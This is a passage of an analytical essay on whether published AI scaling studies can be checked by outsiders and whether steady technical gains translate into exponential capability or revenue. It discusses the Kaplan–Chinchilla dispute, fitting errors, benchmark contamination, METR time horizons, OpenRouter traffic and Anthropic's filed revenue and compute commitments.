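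By a rough estimate from the Chinchilla formula, more data alone could explain only a small part of the 2026 fall. Under the formula, unlimited text of the same kind would lower the Chinchilla model's own loss by about 4%, while OpenAI's loss fell by 16% between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the formula describes mixed text and a company's code probably has a different irreducible loss. But so large a fall very likely also required larger models, better methods or better-chosen data.

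If the figures are accurate, which outsiders cannot yet check, pretraining had not reached its limit in 2024. They are not evidence that adding data revived it. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that Anthropic improved its methods, and gw attributes OpenAI's progress to both delayed research and larger runs. Outsiders could separate these causes only if the companies published the tokens, parameters and compute for each loss, or trained one model on several amounts of the same data and released the results.

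## Whether outsiders can check a scaling study

Premise 4 is that outsiders can trust the published evidence on scaling. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can recalculate the loss curves those companies released in 2026. Research papers usually give more detail than company charts, and other researchers have checked some of these papers thoroughly.

### Reading, recalculating and retraining

In peer review, a few specialists read a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. They spend hours or days on it and usually work from the manuscript alone. They can object to a weak argument or a missing comparison, but they rarely notice an error in the analysis code.

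To reproduce a scaling study, outsiders rerun the analysis on the original measurements, for instance by refitting a formula to the same losses. This needs little more than a laptop if the measurements are available. To replicate the study, they train new models and measure them. This can reveal mistakes in the training as well as in the analysis, but it requires comparable text, a full list of training settings and enough compute.

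Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations for a complete scaling experiment with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The next table estimates the rental cost of this experiment and some larger jobs, assuming a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour.

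| What an outsider would train | Operations | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scaling experiment by Porian and colleagues | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 110 | $270 |
| One run at the largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' nine fixed budgets | 3 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | $5,200 |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 410,000 | $1 million |
| One of the largest current pretraining runs | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $870 million |

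Real costs would be higher, because small models leave a chip partly idle and some runs fail. A university can still afford the first row many times over. Only a few companies could pay for the last row, and they would also need another company's secret training data.

Only some of the landmark papers went through peer review. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the GPT-3 paper in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues' paper in 2022. Hestness and colleagues' 2017 paper and Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on scaling laws came out as preprints, and Porian and colleagues still cited them as preprints in 2024. The companies released their 2026 loss curves in their own posts.

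### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. gave conflicting advice on how to divide a larger compute budget between parameters and tokens. Both found that the best model size grows in proportion to Cᵃ, where C is compute, but Kaplan et al. put a at 0.73 and Hoffmann et al. put it at about 0.5. With 100 times the compute, Kaplan et al. would make the model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann et al. would increase both about tenfold.

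In the two years after Kaplan and colleagues' paper, developers put most of their extra compute into larger models. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter and beat it on a wide range of tests.

Chinchilla's success showed that Hoffmann and colleagues had given better advice than Kaplan and colleagues, but it did not explain why the earlier advice was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same learning-rate schedule in every run. They showed that a schedule poorly matched to the length of a run raises the loss, but not that it changes the best model size.

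Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first copied the main features of Kaplan and colleagues' setup and got nearly the same result as the original. They then changed one feature at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

| Setup | Exponent a | Best number of tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
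| Last layer counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay added | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and other settings tuned, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

When Kaplan and colleagues counted operations, they left out each language model's last layer, which turns internal signals into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This understates compute by about 10% for the larger models in the experiment and about 90% for the smallest, so it distorts the comparison between them.

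Warm-up is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up, about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so its training should have ended long before the warm-up did. Small models therefore had to train on far more text than was efficient, which made the best number of tokens seem to grow slowly with compute.

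The batch size is the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments of its parameters. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at about 524,000 tokens, so training on 100 million tokens allows only about 190 adjustments. When Porian and colleagues chose a suitable batch size and learning rate for each model size, the exponent fell to 0.50. They kept the learning rate constant after warm-up in this final setup, so the result does not require the learning-rate decay that Hoffmann and colleagues had emphasised, although decay does lower the loss.

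Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained much of the disagreement between the two scaling laws without training any large models. They started with how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the parameters that represent individual tokens, because this gave cleaner curves. Embeddings make up about 16 million of the 44 million parameters in the smallest model that Hoffmann and colleagues list, but only about 1% of the parameters in the largest. Leaving them out therefore shrinks small models proportionally much more than large ones, which makes model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

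Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range. When they left out the embedding parameters, the exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models with at most 4.6 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two explanations differ in emphasis, partly because Kaplan and colleagues reported two exponents, 0.88 measured directly and 0.73 after correcting for batch size. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure, while Porian and colleagues start from the direct one and also find the warm-up problem. Both teams agree that the way of counting matters a lot and that learning-rate decay matters little. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the right advice but were mostly wrong about the source of the earlier paper's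 error.

All the flaws that Porian and colleagues identified matter less as models grow. Minor choices therefore distort results most in experiments on small models, which outsiders can most easily afford.

### An interval that would need 600,000 experiments

The second case concerns the exponent a, which Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated in three ways. The first two gave 0.50 and 0.49. The third, which fitted the Chinchilla formula to the losses, gave a suspiciously narrow 80% confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. The fitted formula also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget, although the team had used 20 to train Chinchilla.

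DeepMind had not published the losses, so Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI read them off a chart. They converted the chart into a file that lists the position and colour of every dot. They got each model's size and compute from the dot's position, and its loss from the colour, though only to within about 0.01 because the colour scale had 256 shades. They recovered 245 runs and left out five with unusually high losses that had trained on very little text for their size.

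Their own fit gave a standard error of 0.018 for the exponent, which makes the 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times the published width. Statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower would require 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000 instead of 240. Hoffmann and colleagues probably used fewer than 500.

One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed the cause: the fitting program had stopped too early. Such a program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further steps hardly reduce the error. The DeepMind team had given it the average error per run instead of the total, which made every improvement look over 400 times smaller because there were over 400 runs.

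The same mistake produced the narrow interval. To measure the uncertainty, the team repeated the fit on 100 random samples of the runs. Each repeat also stopped near its starting point, so the answers barely differed.

The paper also rounds the data exponent to 0.28, while a comment left in its source file gives 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value overstates the extra loss from limited training data by about 13%. This explained most of the visible mismatch between the published formula and the recovered losses. Epoch AI's new fit called for about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the paper's other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

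Peer reviewers had accepted the paper with both mistakes in it. Outsiders exposed them in a preprint two years later, and only because the chart happened to be in a format that stored exact positions. If it had been an ordinary image, the recovered values would have been much less precise.

A 2025 robustness study by Schaeffer and colleagues found that the main recommendation, a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, stayed nearly the same despite ambiguous parameter counts. The standard formula disagrees with the published parameter count for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average.

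Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to test the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it constant as compute grew. Adding the same number to every count made the best ratio rise or fall with compute, because the addition changes small models' counts proportionally more than large ones'. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly an error of this second kind, so that counting choice could mislead developers.

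This study reanalysed old runs, so it could not detect a fault in the training itself. The replication by Porian and colleagues is stronger evidence because they trained new models on different data and still arrived at nearly the same rule. When they extended their curve to Chinchilla's compute budget, it predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

### What 51 papers left out

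These two papers received unusual scrutiny because developers spent so much money following their advice. Li and colleagues give a more typical picture. They surveyed 51 papers on scaling and recorded what each one disclosed. Their survey passed review at ICLR, another leading conference, in 2025.

| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
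| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| The scores or the saved models | 17 |

Only a third of the 51 papers provide the measurements needed to reproduce their results. For the rest, an outsider would have to ask the authors for the data or read values off a chart. Fifteen papers don't explain how they counted parameters or operations, the choice that misled Kaplan and colleagues. Of the papers that state how many data points they used, most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers included a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

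Li and colleagues tested whether the missing details matter by fitting scaling laws to the points that Epoch AI had recovered, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and runs of their own. They varied one decision at a time. When they used only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated best ratio at large budgets was below 18, and when they used only models with at least 22, it was above 22. A team that trains only models near the ratio it expects may therefore confirm its own guess.

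The starting point of the fitting program also mattered. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a search that began at Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants ended with nearly the same constants, although a wider search found a better fit. Someone who checks a published law by starting from its own constants could mistake this kind of result for confirmation. Li and colleagues propose a checklist of details that every scaling paper should report. Completing it would take authors very little work, since they must already have made the decisions it covers.

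### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Full disclosure would still not guarantee a reliable forecast, because one set of runs can support several formulas. Here is an invented example. Let x be compute in arbitrary units, and suppose that a team has trained models at budgets from 1 to 100. Two formulas describe the losses about equally well:

first fit: L = 1.80 + 1.20/x^0.200

second fit: L = 1.50 + 1.49/x^0.143

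| Compute | Loss, first fit | Loss, second fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 2.56 | 2.57 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 2.27 |
| 30,000 | 1.95 | 1.84 |

Between 1 and 100 units of compute, the two fitted curves are never more than 0.015 apart, a gap that ordinary noise between training runs could hide. They differ in how they divide the loss into a removable part and an irreducible one. Reaching a loss of 1.95 takes about 33,000 units of compute under the first fit and about 4,300 under the second. The loss can also fall below 1.80 under the second fit, but not under the first.

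Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how large this problem is in real data. They used four sets of runs: Chinchilla's, Llama 3's, a set from Apple and an open collection called Delphi. For each set, they did the following:

1. They fitted the Chinchilla formula with the standard procedure, which starts a search from each of about 3,000 combinations of constants and keeps the best result.
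2. They noted the remaining error of that fit.
3. They searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well.
4. Among these, they picked the fits with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest compute in the set, with 20 tokens per parameter.
5. They compared how much compute the two extreme fits required for the same target loss.

The two answers differed by a factor of 14 in the best of the four sets and 146 in the worst. A company that relied on a single fit could underestimate the cost of reaching a target loss by a factor of ten or more, even if its formula matched all its previous runs.

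The range comes from a long extrapolation, to 300 times the largest run, which is about three and a half years of growth at the fivefold annual pace that Epoch AI estimates. The standard procedure also often missed the best possible fit, with an error 2% to 180% above the minimum, so a more thorough search would eliminate some of the range. But the search Mlodozeniec and Frei used to find extreme fits can miss even more extreme ones, so the true range for the standard procedure could be wider.

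Better optimisation does not always remove the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed an artificial example with ten data points to show this, in which two fits had errors within 0.12% of each other but differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted. Their method reports the whole range of forecasts instead of one curve. It divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any fit in each box could have, and discards the boxes where that error is too large. This takes minutes for formulas with three constants. For the five constants of the Chinchilla formula, calculating a guaranteed range at the necessary precision still requires too much computation.

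A forecast from one of these fits can still be right. *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit* fits Delphi's scaling law to 81 small runs and then checks it against seven larger ones, with up to about 300 times the compute. But a reader who has only the small runs can't tell the successful curve from the others that fit equally well. Forecasts published before the large run deserve much more trust, but companies seldom publish them that early.

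Mlodozeniec did the work as a student researcher at Google DeepMind, where Frei is on staff. Even so, four years after the original paper, they took their Chinchilla data from points that Epoch AI had recovered from DeepMind's own chart. They also took their Llama 3 data from a chart.

### Test questions in secret training data

Benchmark scores can also mislead if the training data contained the test questions with their answers, because the model may have memorised them. Curve fitting can't fix this. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, and a tenth of the questions leaked into its training data. If it has memorised all the leaked answers, it scores 100% on that tenth and 60% on the rest, or 64% overall.

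This kind of contamination is a particular problem for claims about data, because a larger crawl of the web is more likely to contain any given test question. Leaks therefore tend to increase with the amount of data. Some of the apparent gain from more data could then come from leaked answers, and a chart of the scores would look the same either way.

To rule out that a model saw benchmark questions during training, someone has to search the training data for them. Outsiders can't do this when a company keeps its data secret, and even the developers can fail to remove every question. Brown and colleagues tried to remove overlaps with their benchmarks before they trained GPT-3, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They later searched their data and compared scores on clean and affected questions, but outsiders had to rely on their account. A search for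 matching text also misses translated or reworded questions.

Udandarao and colleagues could remove near-copies of their test images from the training data only because the LAION collection was public. Outsiders cannot do the same for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because the training data is not public.

Outsiders can test indirectly for memorisation by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends, or by rewording old questions and seeing whether scores fall. A large drop is good evidence of memorisation, unless the new questions are harder. A small drop is reassuring but doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised answers. Ivanov applied the same idea to loss by measuring it for open models on text newer than any of their training data.

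### Open records, reviewers, private tests and embedded evaluators

Outsiders can check a scaling study most fully when its models are open and come with full training records. Olmo 3's developers released its data and training code, and Porian and colleagues released their code, measurements and saved models. With such releases, anyone can search the training data for test questions, refit the curves or continue a run. However, open runs are much smaller than the largest current ones. Delphi's largest run took about 10²³ operations, which is a third of GPT-3's compute and about a five-thousandth of that used in the largest current runs.

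Small replications are becoming more useful. Lourie and colleagues (October 2026) fitted a scaling law to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip. The law appeared only after very thorough tuning. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size produced no usable curve. With 64 combinations the curve was visible, and with 256 it was accurate.

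Small models need careful tuning because few settings suit them. About 8% of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% for one with 134 million. With careful tuning, even the way of counting parameters made little difference to how well the scaling law predicted loss. Lourie and colleagues still warn that small errors add up over long extrapolations. A university can use their approach to test a new network design, but not to confirm what a company reports about a model a thousand times larger.

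Peer review of a commercial model is also possible. Eight specialists reviewed the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose parameters anyone can download, before Nature published it in September 2025. According to an editorial in the journal, the reviewers asked whether test questions could have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek described its filtering and added results on tests released after the model. The new results were more useful, because readers could not check the filtering without the pretraining data, which the company did not release.

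Private test sets reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the questions off the web. The owner runs the test and publishes only the scores. If the owner also publishes a matching set of questions, a model that does much better on the public set was probably trained on those questions. But testing a closed model requires sending the hidden questions to its developer's servers, and the developer then controls whether they stay secret. Outsiders also can't check the hidden questions for mistakes. Instead of trusting the developer, they have to trust the test's owner, who may depend on developers for money or access.

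The newest remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

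With the right scope, such evaluators could do what no other outsiders can, such as confirm how many tokens a model trained on, search the training data for test questions, or check that a loss curve includes every model it should. The agreements may not cover any of this, since they are about safety and token counts are among the details that companies guard most closely. Readers would also have to take much of the result on trust. When METR published a chart of Anthropic's internal scores, it could release little of the data behind it.

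## From steady gains to the exponential growth investors expect

Even if outsiders had checked every published loss curve, an investor would still not know what a lower loss is worth in money. Premise 5 holds that steady gains amount to exponential growth in capability or revenue, or produce it. People apply the word "exponential" here to four different quantities:

| Quantity | What people measure | What they assume |
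|---|---|---|
| Spending on inputs | Dollars, chips, compute | That someone can afford the next increase |
| Capability over time | Benchmark scores, length of tasks | That equal steps on the scale are equally useful |
| Value of a unit of capability | Very little, mostly prices and traffic | That each further point is worth more than the last |
| Revenue | Sales per quarter, or a run rate | That past growth will continue |

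Exponential growth in one measure doesn't imply exponential growth in another. With logarithmic returns, spending can grow exponentially while scores rise linearly. Revenue can multiply for a few years just because more customers buy much the same product.

### Altman's case for more spending

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the case for continued investment in *Three Observations*, a short essay from February 2025. He claims that:

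1. A model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources behind it, mainly training compute, data and the compute spent on producing answers.
2. The price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and people use much more AI as it gets cheaper.
3. "The socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature."

Altman concludes that he sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". He needs that investment for his own company, but his argument is better than most because he accepts diminishing returns and explains why they might not matter. He lists data as only one of three resources, so he does not claim that data alone would be enough.

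Over the range that developers have tried, smooth curves for loss and some benchmark averages support Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. He also says that gains continue for "arbitrary amounts of money", which nobody can have measured. "Intelligence" has no agreed unit, so the logarithm describes whichever score a researcher picks.

The claim about prices is based partly on measurement. Altman's example is a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If that took 16 months, the price fell about 43-fold a year, which is a steep fall but doesn't match the claimed tenfold rate. A company can also cut prices by accepting a lower profit, and a model that reasons at length uses many more tokens per answer.

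Use has grown. OpenRouter is a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly traffic rose 46-fold, from 5.4 trillion tokens in early December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. This is only one platform, and much of the growth came from agents, whose share of the tokens rose from 19% to 79%. An agent may call a model many times for one task and reread its own work each time, so the amount of finished work did not necessarily grow 46-fold. More use doesn't guarantee more revenue either. If the price falls tenfold and use grows fivefold, customers spend half as much.

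The argument depends most on the claim about value, and Altman gives no figures for it. Super-exponential value means that each extra point of intelligence multiplies value by a larger factor than the last. He illustrates this with a software agent that has the skills of a fairly junior engineer, and then imagines a thousand or a million of them. But the extra value in this example comes from the number of copies, while the intelligence of each stays the same.

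Thresholds are a better reason to expect steep growth. An employer may pay nothing for an agent that gets 60% of a job right, because someone has to redo the work, but pay a lot for one that gets 95% right. A model's value would then jump when it crosses the threshold. It is unclear whether models would keep crossing new thresholds fast enough to produce the curve that Altman describes.

Socioeconomic value is also not the same as profit. Altman himself compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people rarely think about the companies that make transistors. Investors could still earn little even if he is right about all three observations.

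### How much a point has to be worth

In this invented example, a company gains 10 points on an index each time it spends ten times as much on developing a model. "Earnings" are the model's lifetime revenue minus its running costs, before subtracting development costs. The last two columns are based on different assumptions about what a point is worth.

| Development cost | Score | Earnings if 10 points double them | Earnings if 10 points multiply them by 12 |
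|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50 | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 billion | 60 | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| $10 billion | 70 | $2 billion | $72 billion |
| $100 billion | 80 | $4 billion | $864 billion |

If each 10-point gain in score doubles earnings, the company makes $400 million on the smallest model, breaks even on the next, and loses $96 billion on the largest. If each 10-point gain multiplies earnings by 12, every model is more profitable than the one before. The technical progress is the same in both cases. Earnings also grow exponentially with the score in both, so exponential growth in earnings is not enough to make scaling a good investment.

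Let b be the points gained per tenfold increase in spending and m the factor by which one point multiplies earnings. Earnings are then proportional to

spendingᵏ, where k = b × log₁₀ m

Larger models keep paying off only if k is at least 1. When b = 10, that requires each point to raise earnings by about 26%. Earnings that double every 10 points rise only 7% per point (k = 0.30), while earnings that grow twelvefold every 10 points rise 28% per point (k = 1.08). If value grew super-exponentially, m would keep rising and k would eventually pass 1, but the company might run out of money first.

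Cheaper chips and better methods lower the cost in each row, but they also lower it for competitors, who can soon sell a model that matches last year's best score for much less. The company earns the sums in the table only if customers keep paying extra for the newest model.

### METR's task lengths

The best-known exponential in AI capability is METR's time horizon. METR pays people to do software tasks and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of the form

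chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and a sets how quickly success falls off. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in early 2025, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) puts the doubling time over the whole period at 196.5 days (3.6-fold growth a year), close to its original estimate of seven months. According to Metavert, METR's fit from 2023 onward gives a shorter doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), which is sevenfold growth a year, with a range of five- to 11-fold. A fit that starts in 2024 shows even faster growth.

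The latest figures are the least certain because the updated test has few tasks that the best models still fail. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (METR, 2026). METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, calls the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

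According to Metavert, reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. As of October 2026, METR had not published time horizons for several newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the trend since early 2026 is unclear.

### The choice of vertical scale

A deeper objection is that the exponential comes from the choice of unit. METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length, from seconds to many hours. Solving a few per cent more of them therefore multiplies the horizon by a roughly constant factor, about two for every 6 percentage points. If a model that solves half the tasks has a horizon of one hour, the same results look like this on two scales:

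| Share of tasks solved | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 56% | 2 hours |
| 62% | 4 hours |
| 68% | 8 hours |

If a model gained 6 points every few months, a chart of the left column would show a straight line and a chart of the right column an exponential curve. METR's real results follow much the same pattern. The share of tasks solved rises almost in a straight line until about 2024 and in a steeper straight line after that. Models rank in the same order on both charts, but the charts can't establish how much better one model is than another.

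Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and its successor, only a few months later, had one of about 12. If hours measured capability directly, that seven-hour gain would, oddly, exceed all previous progress in AI, from the first programs to Opus 4.5. Differences between people also cast doubt on hours as a direct measure. On some tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the outside contractors METR had timed, but hardly anyone would call them ten times as intelligent.

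Employers pay for labour by the hour, so defenders of the time horizon can argue that it is closer to economic value than a test percentage. The argument has some merit, and it makes task length more relevant to investors than most benchmarks. But a model that can do tasks twice as long with 50% reliability doesn't necessarily do twice as much paid work. The horizon at 80% reliability is much shorter, and Metavert reports that the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons has stayed about the same as models have improved. Epoch AI's capabilities index also has no natural unit, so its straighter trend can't settle the question. Estimating what capability is worth requires looking at what customers do.

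### Whether developers pay for the best model

In October 2026, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* estimated that a 10-point lead in measured intelligence went with 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) cautions that this is a correlation and that traffic is not a count of users.

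Twenty per cent more traffic for a 10-point lead is less than 2% a point, far below the 26% in the worked example. The two are only loosely comparable, because the example uses invented points and measures earnings rather than traffic. A lead over rivals is also different from progress over time. If every model improves by 10 points, no company gains a lead, but new uses may open up and the whole market may multiply. OpenRouter's traffic grew 46-fold in roughly the period when the reward for a lead shrank. The finding is therefore better evidence of how much one company gains from being ahead than of the total value of better models.

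The Stochastic Parrot's *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026), an automated statistical analysis, found no detectable link between benchmark scores and token use among 26 models on OpenRouter. The model with the highest score ranked fifth in use. For a model with a 10-point lead, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the traffic to 49% more. The Information's 20% is within that range, so the two results are compatible. The analysis covered only models among the 50 most used. A weak model makes that list only if it has another attraction, such as a low price, which would hide part of any link between quality and use.

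Price clearly matters to these developers. Selland (2026) reports in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* that from early August to mid-September 2026, about 80% of OpenRouter's volume went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% to models at $5 or more. He was testing the management scholar Clayton Christensen's idea of overshooting, in which a market leader offers more performance than most customers will pay for. According to the venture investor Tunguz, 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models that are not state of the art. The six models that handle most of those tokens deliver about 77% of the best performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5.

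Investors can misjudge revenue if they look only at shares of tokens, though. Suppose that 84% of tokens sold at 2.5% of the top price and the other 16% at the full price. The full-price tokens would still bring in 88% of the revenue. Real prices vary more, but a company can lose most of the traffic and keep most of the revenue. Many large companies also buy directly from a laboratory, so their purchases don't appear on OpenRouter.

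### Anthropic's revenue

Company accounts are better evidence on revenue than marketplace traffic. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration to sell shares to the public, is dated 26 October, and the company added third-quarter results on 2 November. The table combines figures from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* with the third-quarter revenue that Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

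| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $0.79 billion | – |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | – |
| April to June 2026 | over $11.5 billion | 2.4-fold |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5-fold |

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Few companies have grown this fast. But exponential growth requires a constant growth rate, and Anthropic's fell sharply within the year.

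Anthropic's run rate, which scales current sales up to a full year, provides more recent data. It was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that it reached about $81 billion on 31 October, $10 billion more than a month before. The next table compares these figures with a straight line and an exponential curve that have the same start and end points.

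| Date | Reported run rate | Adding $7.2 billion a month | Growing 25% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | $45 billion | $27 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $71 billion | $74 billion | $65 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | $81 billion | $81 billion |

The straight line fits much better. Four points can't establish a law, but in 2026 Anthropic's sales seem to have grown by a similar amount each month rather than by a similar percentage. Another year of growth would bring the run rate to about $170 billion on the straight line and about $1.1 trillion on the exponential. Anthropic warns in the filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*).

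Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the weak third quarter mainly to competition. Several of Anthropic's models disappointed users while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and summer may also have reduced demand. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the $10 billion gain in October fits that forecast. If he is right, companies lose a lot of revenue when their models fall behind, which is some evidence that developers still care about quality.

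Accounting choices also affect these numbers. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic reports some sales gross that other companies report net. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, the company reports $100 of revenue under gross accounting and $80 under net. This makes comparisons between companies unreliable, but it changes the growth rate only if the share of such sales changes.

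Profit has been less steady than revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it bought about $5 billion of short-term compute, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is a poor measure of the business because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation, as The Register explains in a passage Tsai also quotes.

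### Spending that depends on future revenue

Exponential growth is easiest to document in AI's inputs. The compute behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. For the narrower group of frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates that compute grows fivefold a year. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia's revenue, a rough guide to chip supply, rose 106% in a year, and that the company expects 70% growth in its 2028 financial year while supply stays tight. Computing capacity grows faster than revenue because each dollar buys a better chip every year.

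By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Smaller totals in the press cover only part of this, such as the $417 billion for future compute and infrastructure leases in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). The $451.6 billion averages over $100 billion a year, more than Anthropic's $81 billion revenue run rate in October. Anthropic can meet these bills only if revenue keeps growing or investors cover the difference.

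PitchBook (2026), which supplies data to investors, calculated what would justify the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic reached in May. In 2030, the company would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue and would have to keep 40% to 50% of it after the direct costs of serving customers, a share known as the gross margin. PitchBook estimated the margin at about 44% in the second quarter, but nobody can yet confirm revenue for 2030. Starting from $81 billion, revenue would have to grow by roughly 50% to 60% a year to reach the target. That is exponential growth if it lasts, though far slower than in 2026. An investor can therefore think the valuation is fair without believing that revenue will keep multiplying by 13.

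Training costs could absorb a large part of that revenue. At current rental prices, one of the largest pretraining runs costs about $870 million. If compute grew fivefold a year for four more years and chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, such a run would cost about $110 billion, or a quarter to a third of PitchBook's revenue range. If compute grew only 3.3-fold a year, it would cost about $21 billion.

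Premise 5 is partly circular. Steady technical gains are supposed to produce revenue growth, but they also depend on it, because developers have to pay for any growth in inputs that better chips and methods don't provide.

### Adoption and returns in the wider economy

Generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, and 88% of organisations now use AI somewhere. Only 12% have yet to adopt it, so most further growth will have to come from organisations that use AI more heavily or pay more for it.

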